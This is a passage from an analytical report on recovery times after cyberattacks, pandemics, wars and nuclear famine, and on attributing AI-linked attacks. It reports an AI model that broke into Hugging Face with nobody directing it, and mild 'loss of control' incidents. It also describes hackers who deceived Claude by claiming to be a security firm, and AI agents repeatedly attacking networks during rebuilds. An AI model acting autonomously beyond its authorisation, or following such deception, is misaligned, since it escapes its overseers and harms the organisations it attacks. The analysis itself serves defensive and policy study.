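| Ahold Delhaize | Disclosed October 12, 2026 | Shops stayed open | Dutch home deliveries from October 23 | Repairs continuing on November 4 |

The shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shows how far apart these dates can be. Staff shut the pipeline themselves after a ransom note appeared on a control-room screen, because they could not tell how far the intruders had got. Colonial's *Media Statement Update* records that the company moved about 41 million gallons over the next four days, partly by running some lines by hand. That was roughly a tenth of its usual volume. Panic-buying left filling stations in 11 states and Washington, D.C., temporarily without fuel.

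The pipeline was carrying normal volumes after 10 days, but Colonial's internal systems took longer to recover. On June 3 the chief executive, Joe Blount, told NPR (2021) that operations were "definitely not fully restored" and that months of work remained. Colonial had paid more than $4 million on the first day for keys to unlock its data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Blount found the keys helpful but "not perfect", and the company was still working on seven finance systems that had been down since the attack.

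The gap was wider at Change Healthcare, which handles about one in three American healthcare transactions. It disconnected its systems after criminals broke in. Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported that three weeks later, all its major pharmacy and payment systems were online and it was handling more than 99 percent of its earlier claim volume. But some pharmacies were still offline, and the Defense Health Agency's *Full Military Pharmacy Operations Restored After Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024) did not announce a return to normal for military pharmacies until April.

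The clearinghouse, which passes bills from hospitals to insurers, took until November to restore, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse*. Even then, some functions were incomplete, and the attack had cost about $2 billion, according to TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack* (2024). Change also had to win back customers who had moved to its competitors.

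Maersk lost almost all of its computers to NotPetya but kept most of its business. According to Supply Chain Dive, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in 10 days, a job that would normally take at least six months. Volume fell by only 20 percent in that time, which is a loss of about two days of normal shipping by the measure of lost function used earlier. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk's global cyber* that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Both figures may be right if the first covers the machines Maersk needed most urgently, but five weeks is the safer figure for planning.

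Merck recovered more slowly because it had to restart chemical production as well as computers. A month after the attack it was packaging medicines again but still not making bulk ingredients, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Merck & Co API operations hit by cyberattack yet to restart production* (2017). Mezher (2017) reported in *Merck* that the company lost $135 million in sales and borrowed vaccine from a US government stockpile. Patients kept getting the vaccine, but Merck's results for the year recorded only a "partial replenishment" of the borrowed doses, so the stockpile was still smaller six months after the attack.

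After a cyberattack, Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, made no cars for more than five weeks and took about 11 weeks to return to normal production. Its suppliers lost their income during the shutdown. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the shutdown cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The attack destroyed no machinery, but the estimated loss exceeds California's $1 billion figure if lost production counts as damage to property.

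In October 2026, attackers entered the systems of Ahold Delhaize, which owns the largest Dutch supermarket chain, Albert Heijn. The company has disclosed little about how they got in, so it is unclear whether they used AI. Like Colonial, it turned off many of its systems as a precaution. On October 19, Ahold Delhaize (2026) reported that every shop had stayed open and that Belgian online shopping was already working fully. Albert Heijn customers waited 11 days for home deliveries, and some of the chain's shelves emptied in the meantime. Deliveries had resumed by October 23 (Best, 2026, *Albert Heijn resumes online deliveries after cyber outage*).

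Ahold Delhaize estimated that the cyberattack would cost it €200 million to €250 million in sales and €75 million to €100 million in operating profit, not including the cost of repairs, according to Gore-Langton's *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* (2026). The company's shares still rose 2.4 percent on the day it announced these figures, because its results for the previous quarter had beaten expectations, according to trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Ahold Millionen* (2026).

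The CrowdStrike failure is the closest thing to an experiment on how much an intruder delays recovery. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. There was no attacker, and nobody had stolen or scrambled any data. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair the crashed computers, at first one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that the company introduced an automated repair on the fourth day. Delta, the most disrupted airline, returned to normal after six days, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*.

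Hospitals recovered much faster. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, detected by scanning their systems over the internet. Of the disruptions timed in one set of scans, 58 percent ended within six hours and 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours. In another set, which tracked connections to patient records, the median duration was 5.1 hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to use paper and other emergency procedures, it relies on them for more than 24 days on average. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, since a few very long outages can raise a mean a great deal, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. Much of it probably reflects the time needed to remove an intruder, check every system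 and replace lost data.

### Power cuts with and without broken equipment

The first known cyberattack to cut off a public power supply took place on December 23, 2015, when attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and left about 225,000 customers without power. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also disabled equipment that let the companies control substations remotely, so staff kept running parts of the network manually long after power returned. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour.

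These recoveries were quick because the breakers still worked and the companies employed people who knew how to operate them. Recovery would take much longer if an attack ruined large transformers. Manufacturers build many of them to order, some weigh hundreds of tons, and utilities can't always swap them because voltages and designs differ. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for a new large transformer, or about a year and a half to four years.

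A region can still have power while it waits for replacement transformers. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility prevented a major blackout by rerouting electricity around the site, and it repaired the substation in 27 days. Rerouting works when a network has spare capacity nearby. If the attackers had hit many substations in the same region, the utility might not have been able to reroute the electricity.

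Suppose a region loses 20 large transformers of equal capacity, has five spares that fit, can repair five in a month, and must order the remaining 10 with a two-year wait. It regains half of the lost capacity within a month and then no more for another 23 months. It would probably ration electricity by district and hour for most of that time. These figures are invented, but they show why fast early repairs don't reliably predict when recovery will be complete. No cyberattack has yet destroyed large transformers on this scale.

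### After COVID-19

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and ended the emergency on May 5, 2023. Those 39 months are a poor measure of recovery, because some things returned to normal long before the emergency ended and others still had not years afterward.

World output recovered first, passing its pre-pandemic level in 2021. That level is the benchmark for whether people could buy as much as before. To measure the growth they had missed, output has to be compared with earlier forecasts, and the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2023 that it was still about 3.4 percent below what the Fund had forecast before the pandemic.

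Schools were fully closed for about 20 weeks on average in the first two years of the pandemic, though this varied widely between countries. Reopening schools did not restore the lost learning. American pupils' average scores on the national reading tests fell between 2019 and 2022, and had fallen further by 2024, long after nearly all schools had reopened. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to the pandemic, because some scores were already falling before it. But the pupils who missed the most school will finish their education before any full recovery.

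Hospitals also built up a backlog during the pandemic. In England, about 4.6 million cases were waiting for planned treatment in February 2020. The list kept growing after the worst waves of infection, peaked at almost 7.8 million in September 2023, and was still about 7.4 million in the autumn of 2025. It had already been growing before the pandemic, and strikes later slowed treatment. To clear a backlog, a hospital has to treat patients faster than it did before. Suppose it normally treats 100 patients a week, as many as join the list, and falls 1,000 behind. If it then treats 105 a week, clearing the backlog takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years.

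American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, then passed its earlier level in 2024, when it reached 79.0. Part of the later rise came from a fall in drug overdose deaths. Life expectancy is an estimate of how long people would live if one year's death rates continued, so it can recover fully despite the lives lost.

COVID-19 killed mostly older people, so power stations, farms and water companies kept most of their workers. That makes it an optimistic guide to an engineered pandemic. A disease that killed or frightened away a large share of working-age people could interrupt power, food and water supplies, and no recent pandemic shows how long they would take to restore.

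### After bombing and war

Ukraine has had to repair its power system repeatedly since Russia began systematically attacking it in October 2022. A missile attack on November 23 of that year cut electricity to most of the country and disconnected its nuclear power stations from the grid. Engineers reconnected the stations within about two days, but households still had long scheduled power cuts. The quick repairs depended on stored parts, donated equipment, and crews who had practised the same work for weeks.

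By 2024 the attacks were doing damage faster than crews could repair it. Between March and May, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half its peak demand the previous winter. The International Energy Agency estimated that the country had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. Repaired transformers were still at risk because Russia could hit the same substations again. The World Bank and its partners calculated at the end of 2024 that recovery and reconstruction nationwide would cost $524 billion over 10 years, nearly three times Ukraine's annual output.

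Countries have rebuilt after worse damage once the fighting stopped. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in the Japanese cities it targeted. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein found that most cities regained their earlier population relative to the others within about 15 years after the war. Nagasaki's population returned to its pre-war growth path by about 1960 and Hiroshima's by about 1975. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011), Miguel and Roland found that the most heavily bombed districts were no poorer than others about 25 years after the war.

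These studies are encouraging, but they compare places within countries that recovered. If bombing had made all of Vietnam poorer, comparing its districts could not detect it. Both countries also kept functioning governments and had decades of peace at home to rebuild. A city that regains its population has mostly gained new residents, so the figures don't measure how well the original residents recovered.

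### Food production after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could delay recovery even in countries that no bomb hit. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail because of cold and shorter growing seasons.

*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) simulated maize production at more than 38,000 places under six amounts of soot. With 5 million tonnes, roughly what researchers associate with a regional war, annual production fell by 7 percent. With 150 million tonnes, associated with an all-out war between the United States and Russia, it fell by 80 percent. Production took 7 to 12 years to recover. Switching to varieties that mature faster in cold conditions raised production by about 10 percent compared with doing nothing, if farmers could get the seed.

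In the worst case, grain reserves would run out long before food production recovered. The world stores roughly 30 percent of the grain it consumes in a year. If countries shared these stocks perfectly, they could cover a 7 percent fall in grain production for about four years, but an 80 percent fall for only four and a half months. People could stretch the stocks by eating grain that normally feeds animals or becomes fuel, but countries might also stop exporting. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that more than 2 billion people could die of hunger after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

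Those estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled the fires from a regional war in more detail and found that most of the soot stayed low, where rain would soon remove it. Other researchers have replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon. No modern war has burned dozens of cities within days, so there are no observations that could settle the disagreement. The estimate that farming would take 7 to 12 years to recover is therefore conditional on the soot reaching the upper atmosphere.

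### What sets recovery time

Some repairs can happen at the same time, while others have to wait for earlier ones. A power company can reload its software while a factory builds a replacement transformer, but it can't connect the transformer until the factory delivers it. The slowest necessary job therefore determines how long recovery takes. If software takes 10 days, staff training 30 and a transformer 700, halving the time for the first two doesn't shorten the recovery.

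When a company loses its data, finding a clean copy is often the slowest part of recovery. After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had backups of many individual servers but had lost the machines that recorded who could use its network. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, the only surviving copy of those records was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived, so Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. A backup connected to the network is likely to be lost along with everything else, and restoring one that already contains the intruder's code lets the intruder back in.

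When someone has to visit every machine, recovery time depends on how many skilled people are available. If technicians needed 15 minutes for each of the 8.5 million computers that crashed in July 2024, the repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work. Working 10 hours a day, 100,000 technicians would finish in about two days, and 10,000 would need three weeks. Maersk could bring in more than 130 people from Deloitte because few other companies of its size needed them that week. In a national attack, hundreds of victims would compete for the same teams.

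Financial support after a cyberattack matters most for organisations that depend on the victim. Change Healthcare lent $8.5 billion to hospitals and clinics that could not collect their bills, and the British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to protect Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers. Computers can still be restored after months offline, but a small supplier with no income may have to close within weeks. If it does, the victim has to find a new supplier as well as restore its systems.

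When most organisations rely on the same few suppliers and one fails, the other suppliers may be too small to take over its work. If three equal companies process a country's medical bills and one fails, the other two must each take on 50 percent more work. With ten such companies, the remaining nine would each take on only about 11 percent more. A shared supplier can also speed recovery, since one repair helps all its customers. CrowdStrike's automated fix helped in this way, but only after many customers had spent three days working by hand.

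Recovery takes longer if the attacker is still present. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* describes how its team at Maersk had to take the malware apart to make sure it would not infect the new machines, and checked more than 1,200 rebuilt servers in 10 days. Ukraine takes an equivalent precaution by building concrete shelters around transformers, which uses labour and materials that could otherwise go into repairs.

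### How AI could change repair

AI could delay recovery most seriously by making it cheap to attack the same victim again. A human team usually moves on once it has stolen what it wanted, but an AI agent could keep testing a half-rebuilt network for a few dollars a day, while the defenders are working in a hurry with some of their usual protection switched off.

The effect can be much larger than it looks. Suppose a rebuild takes D days of uninterrupted work, successful intrusions come at random with an average of M days between them, and each one destroys all the progress so far. The expected time to finish is

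T = M × (e^(D/M) − 1)

If D is five weeks, as it was at Maersk, and intrusions come every 70 days on average, the rebuild takes about 45 days instead of 35. It takes 60 days if they come every 35 days, and 321 if they come every 10, because the defenders then rarely get five weeks in a row without an intrusion. The intervals are invented, and a real intruder would seldom destroy everything.

Under the same formula, two defences would shorten recovery. If engineers divide the network into five parts, each needing a week, and can seal each part once it is finished, an intruder destroys only the current week's work. With intrusions every 10 days, the expected time falls from 321 days to about 51. If AI instead halves the work from 35 days to 17.5, the expected time falls to about 48 days. The same speed-up would save only 17.5 days if the attacker had left, so faster repair saves far more time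 when the attacker is persistent.

AI can speed up some recovery work, as it did when Hugging Face investigated its July break-in. It can read records, compare programs with clean copies and write replacements for old software. It helps much less when people are waiting for equipment. Suppose AI did all the analysis and planning five times as fast. A network that needed 25 days of such work and 10 days of other work would recover in 15 days instead of 35. A power station that needed 20 days of planning and a 700-day wait for a transformer would recover in 704 days instead of 720.

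Dependence on AI services could cancel some of these gains. Colonial's staff could run parts of the pipeline by hand, and Ukraine's engineers could close breakers, because both still had the skills and manual controls. A company that has let an AI system schedule its deliveries for five years may have neither. If many companies use the same AI provider, its failure would disrupt them all on the same day, as Change Healthcare's failure disrupted clinics across the United States.

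Recovery would take longer if an AI system caused the disaster, because the provider might have to switch off the model its customers needed for repairs. OpenAI could isolate its research model in July without harming customers because it had not released the model, but isolating a widely used product would be much more disruptive. Repair teams can reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model on their own computers.

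Over the next few years, AI will probably shorten recovery from ordinary attacks on software, but it could lengthen recovery when an attacker keeps returning. AI is unlikely to much change the wait for electrical transformers or the years that schools and hospitals need to clear backlogs.

### Recovery by type of catastrophe

In the table below, full recovery means that people have restored everything they can. The ranges come from the cases above, so an unprecedented disaster could fall outside them.

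| Type of catastrophe | Time to first service | Time to full recovery | Permanent losses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data and software | Hours to about six weeks | Weeks to nine months or more | Leaked secrets, failed suppliers, deaths from delayed care | Strong for single companies, weak for attacks on a whole country |
| Cyberattack that destroys large equipment | Hours where operators can reroute supply, otherwise weeks or months | About 18 months to four years if factories must build replacements | Deaths during long outages | Moderate for delivery times, weak for the attack itself, which has no precedent on this scale |
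| Pandemic like COVID-19 | Essential services mostly continued, and schools were closed for about 20 weeks on average | One to two years for output, about five for American life expectancy, longer for learning and hospital backlogs | Millions of deaths, lasting illness, some lost schooling | Strong for COVID-19, weak for a deadlier disease |
| Conventional war or repeated strikes | Hours to days for electricity, if spare parts and crews are available | Roughly 10 to 30 years after the fighting stops | Deaths, injuries, sometimes territory | Strong, though mostly from countries that had lasting peace |
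| Nuclear war | Unknown in the countries hit | 7 to 12 years for maize production in simulations, unknown for everything else | From tens of millions to billions of deaths | Weak, because it depends on disputed estimates of soot |
| Loss of control of AI systems | Days to weeks in the mild incidents of July 2026 | Unknown, and possibly never | Possibly human control itself | Very weak, because no severe case has occurred |

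## Whether the cause and the culprit can be identified

A hospital can rebuild its computers without knowing who attacked them, but a government needs to know that before it can punish the attacker. To attribute an AI-linked event, investigators have to find out whether anyone intended the harm, whether an AI system was involved, which system it was, and who directed it. They can often answer one of these questions long before the others.

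| Event in 2026 | Did anyone intend the harm? | Was AI involved? | Which system? | Who directed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on the school in Minab | Reports suggest a mistake about the building | Yes, in choosing targets for the campaign | Maven, though its role in this strike is disputed | The US military |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No human did | Yes | OpenAI's models | Nobody |
| Attacks on French supermarket refrigeration | Apparently | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
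| Intrusions at South Korean banks | Yes | Yes | ARTEX and several language models | Unconfirmed |

The type of attack largely determines what evidence survives and how long investigators need to interpret it.

### Cyberattacks

Investigators usually compare an intruder's code and servers with those from earlier attacks. They also look at who the victims were, what language the intruder used and what hours the intruder worked. Governments can add evidence from intercepted messages and informants, which they seldom make public.

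NotPetya, the malware that hit Maersk and Merck on June 27, 2017, displayed a ransom demand like ordinary ransomware. Within about a day, researchers found that victims who paid could not get their data back, so its purpose was probably destruction. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on February 15, 2018, 233 days after the attack and about six months after Maersk had rebuilt its systems. The Washington Post had reported that the CIA reached the same conclusion in November 2017, so at least part of the delay came after that. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, more than three years after the attack.

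Private companies can name a culprit much faster. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) blamed a China-linked group for a campaign that had begun only 12 days earlier. But Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim. A company that sells security products loses less from a mistaken accusation than a government does if it acts on one.

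### Outbreaks

When a disease breaks out, investigators may not be able to tell whether it was an attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 were easy to recognize as an attack because some envelopes held threatening notes as well as powder. Doctors diagnosed the first patient on October 4, and the intent was obvious by the middle of the month.

The FBI spent years looking for the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, and for much of that time it investigated the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Meanwhile, researchers found four distinctive mutations in the spores from the letters and looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced them to a single flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, and the FBI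 closed the case in 2010. A year later, a National Research Council review concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases, but almost seven years later they still disagree about whether it spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely, although several other American agencies had leaned towards a natural origin. In June 2025, an expert group at the World Health Organization found that most of the available evidence supported spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

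If a pathogen is clearly engineered, its DNA may point to the laboratory that designed it. Genetic engineers tend to reuse components and design choices, so software can learn to recognise their work. Nielsen and Voigt, in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (2018), trained a neural network on designs that laboratories had deposited with Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA to researchers. The network named the right laboratory 48 percent of the time. Alley, Turpin and colleagues raised this to about 70 percent in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020), and the right laboratory was among their program's top 10 guesses about 85 percent of the time. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (2022), by Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, reports that the best entries in a public competition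 improved on earlier programs by about 10 percentage points on both measures.

These programs chose among laboratories whose work was in their training data, and most of the designs were small rings of DNA, not whole viruses. If a program is right 80 percent of the time when the culprit's laboratory is in its training data, but there is only a 25 percent chance that it is, the program would name the right laboratory only 20 percent of the time. Even a correct match wouldn't show who made the pathogen or whether someone stole it.

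The finished virus would not show whether AI was involved. If a chatbot had explained why a culture kept dying, for example, investigators would need the attacker's computer or the AI company's records to find the conversation. AI could also rewrite a design so that it no longer resembled its maker's earlier work, though each change might stop it from working.

### Missiles and small drones

A large missile usually narrows the list of suspects quickly. Only a few armed forces own each type, satellites and radar can detect many launches, and the wreckage often includes parts with serial numbers. Building a case that would convince a court can still take years. A missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. American officials said within days that the missile had come from territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Dutch-led investigators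 took 26 months to announce the type of missile and the launch site, and a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence more than eight years after the crash. Investigators never fully established why the missile crew had fired.

Anyone can buy a small drone and launch it from a car park. If its range is 10 kilometres, the launch point could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres around the target. Doubling the range quadruples the area. A pilot's radio signal is some of the best evidence because it can lead police to the pilot, but a drone that finds its own target doesn't need that signal.

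In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police arrested two people and released them without charge, then closed the investigation nine months later without finding anyone responsible. Nobody recovered a drone. An armed drone attack would usually leave wreckage, and software recovered from it might show whether the drone had selected its own target. But the parts could be identical to those in thousands of other drones, so they might not reveal who launched it.

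### The records that AI leaves

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can see what its customers ask for. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how this exposed a group of hackers. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent 10 days working out the extent of the operation while it closed accounts and warned victims. The hackers had told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for a security firm, then used it to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group.

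Such logs can show that AI was involved, which model the attacker used and what the attacker wanted. They are weaker evidence of who the attacker is, because an attacker can open an account under a false name. Anthropic also published few of the technical details that outsiders needed to check its conclusion about China.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has logs of its use. Genians, a South Korean security company, has found several signs that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, has already used or experimented with locally run language models.

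AI agents do leave another kind of evidence, since they often save instructions, notes and transcripts that a human hacker would not have written down. If the attacker stores these files carelessly, investigators can read a step-by-step account of the attack. Paganini (2026), in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, describes an exposed folder that the security company Hunt.io found in June. Its 2,431 files included source code stolen from victims and notes in Chinese. Cases like this make attribution look easier than it is, because researchers are much less likely to find attackers who secure their files.

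AI also makes it easier to frame somebody else. Attackers did this before language models existed. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of its code appeared to match that of a North Korean group. The security company Kaspersky showed a month later that somebody had forged the match, and American prosecutors eventually charged Russian officers with the attack. That forgery required expertise, but a language model could now help an attacker write messages in another group's style, adapt that group's published malware and keep to the group's usual working hours.

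Some of the clues investigators rely on will therefore lose value. Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* reports that Genians linked a set of attacks to Kimsuky partly through language patterns, targets and past activity, all of which an impostor could study. An impostor would have more trouble taking over a server the group had controlled for years, or faking a private conversation among its members for a spy agency to intercept.

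### The South Korean bank intrusions

A series of intrusions at South Korean financial companies came to light on September 30, 2026, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). Moon's *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026) reports that regulators later confirmed incidents at 16 companies and that the personal information of roughly 100,000 people was exposed.

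Investigators took a week to establish that AI was involved. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on October 7. Coker (2026) explains in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the researchers linked all the attacks to one internet address. The server there held a document that led them to a second server in Hong Kong, as well as a copy of ARTEX, a tool that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in networks. Both servers had folders that anyone could open, so CrowdStrike could read the attacker's files without asking an AI company for its logs.

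| AI product | What CrowdStrike found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, developed in China | A working copy and its configuration files | How the attacker found flaws and broke in |
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Use as the main language model behind ARTEX | Which model guided most of the hacking |
| GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Use in additional Claude Code sessions | That some of these sessions did not run on Claude |
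| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Instructions in Chinese for testing networks, session histories and memory files, including questions about where to sell Korean data and a request for a CV | The attacker's language, possible motive and possible identity |

It is hard to say which AI system was responsible for the attack on South Korean banks. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the published report doesn't identify the model behind every session. Anthropic may have no record of the sessions that ran on GLM or Grok. The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so DeepSeek's logs might show only the reseller's account.

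The evidence about who did it is much weaker. The CV described a 26-year-old in Maoming, in southern China, who had studied at South China University of Technology. But the user had first entered a September 2007 birth date, which would make them 19, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, reports that CrowdStrike could not firmly connect the personal details to the attacker. On October 8, police were still considering both an individual and an organised group. They had found 28 internet addresses, most of them used only to hide the attacker's tracks.

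CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the use of ARTEX and the prompts in Chinese, according to the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Neither is strong evidence by itself, because anyone could download ARTEX at the time and a language model can translate a prompt into Chinese. The motive is also uncertain. The attacker asked where to sell the data, but according to Bot Mutiny, the files contained no specific plan to make money from it.

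Later that month, the group that CrowdStrike links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. This made ARTEX even less useful as a clue, because attackers who don't know each other can use the same tool. CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts in that campaign too, but one of the language models remains unidentified, according to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026).

Investigators used to rule out suspects who lacked the skill for an attack. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon that AI had supplied all of the technical ability in the Korean case. If an inexperienced person can break into a bank with AI, investigators have to consider far more suspects.

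### What a clue is worth

The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears when the suspect is guilty than when somebody else is. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds of guilt after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if guilty ÷ chance of the clue if innocent)

Suppose investigators begin with even odds that a group carried out an attack. They then find a piece of code that appears in 80 percent of the group's attacks and 20 percent of everyone else's. That code is four times as likely to appear if the group is guilty, so the odds become four to one, a probability of 80 percent.

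Now suppose that AI lets four in ten of the other attackers copy the code. It then appears in 52 percent of their attacks, so it is only about 1.5 times as likely to appear if the group is guilty as if it is innocent. Finding it now raises the probability of guilt to only 60 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how the possibility of forgery weakens even a genuine clue.

Collecting more clues doesn't necessarily help. With two equally plausible suspects, three independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely if a given suspect is guilty, would raise the probability of that suspect's guilt from 50 to about 77 percent. If one impostor could have planted all three as easily as one, they are worth little more than a single clue, and the probability rises only to about 60 percent. With ten equally plausible suspects, even a clue four times as likely under guilt would raise the probability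 only from 10 to about 31 percent.

Whether 80 percent is enough depends on what a government plans to do. If punishing the right group brings a benefit B and punishing the wrong one does harm H, acting is worthwhile when

probability of guilt ÷ probability of innocence > H ÷ B

A government that is 80 percent sure who was responsible should respond only if the harm from being wrong would be less than four times the benefit of being right. That could justify temporarily freezing money or confronting the suspected government in private, since officials can reverse or apologise for either. It would not justify a missile strike, which could kill innocent people and start a war. At 60 percent, the limit falls to 1.5 times, which could justify closer surveillance and requests for records, but hardly a public accusation.

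### Decisions that can't wait for a culprit

Retaliation and prosecution both depend on knowing who was responsible, and a criminal court normally requires much more than 80 percent certainty. To withdraw a model, its developer must know which system caused the harm, but not who was using it. Withdrawal may achieve little if the attacker has alternatives. The Korean attacker used at least three language models, so losing one might have caused only a short delay.

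ARTEX's developer stopped releasing public versions while police were still looking for a suspect, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Versions based on the earlier code are still available in English and Korean, according to Bot Mutiny.

Isolation, treatment and repair can begin immediately, before anyone has identified the culprit. South Korean officials told financial companies to check every system that outsiders could reach, and warned customers about scams the day before CrowdStrike published its report. In 2001, American health officials advised about 10,000 people who might have inhaled anthrax to take antibiotics for 60 days, almost seven years before the FBI was ready to accuse Ivins. Doctors could choose the treatment without knowing who had mailed the bacteria, because the choice depended on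 which drugs worked against them.

Responders need some facts about the cause. A bank that doesn't know how an intruder got in may restore its systems with the same weakness, and engineers dealing with a runaway AI agent have to find the computers it is running on. But they can usually learn these things sooner than they can identify the culprit. A government that decides how to protect people separately from whom to accuse can act at once on the first and take longer over the second. The extra time matters because accusing the wrong country could start a conflict.

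### Deterrence without certainty

Some people object that a government that waits for proof will never deter anyone. Attackers don't need to be certain of punishment to be deterred by it. A group that would gain $10 million from an attack should hesitate if it faces a one-in-four chance of a $50 million penalty, because the expected penalty is $12.5 million. Governments have also acted on disputed evidence. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea in January 2015, six weeks after the hack of Sony Pictures became public, although some security researchers still doubted that North Korea was responsible.

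This is a good argument against demanding proof, but it leaves out the risk of punishing the innocent. A threat deters a group only to the extent that attacking makes punishment more likely. Suppose a government punishes the group whenever the code from the earlier example appears, and the punishment would cost the group $50 million. Suppose also that other people will carry out an attack if the group does not. Before anyone forges the code, attacking raises the group's chance of punishment from 20 to 80 percent, an expected cost of $30 million. Once others forge it, attacking raises the chance only from 52 to 80 percent, and the expected cost falls to $14 million. The threat would then no longer deter an attack worth $20 million to the group.

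Mistaken blame can also encourage other attackers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) mathematically models a defender who sees only unreliable evidence about who attacked. In the model, if one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more willing to attack.

A government can preserve more of the deterrent by punishing only when it has evidence that is hard to forge, such as intercepted orders or payments to the people involved. But to convince its allies, it may have to reveal how it got that evidence, and the attackers would then know what to hide next time.

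## How a recoverable shock could become permanent

After most disasters, the survivors eventually rebuild services and institutions and run their own affairs again. People disagree about whether any catastrophe likely within the next five years could permanently prevent that. Optimists point out that humanity has recovered from plagues, world wars and the fall of empires. Others reply that those disasters left unaffected people who could help, and that an AI-linked catastrophe might not.

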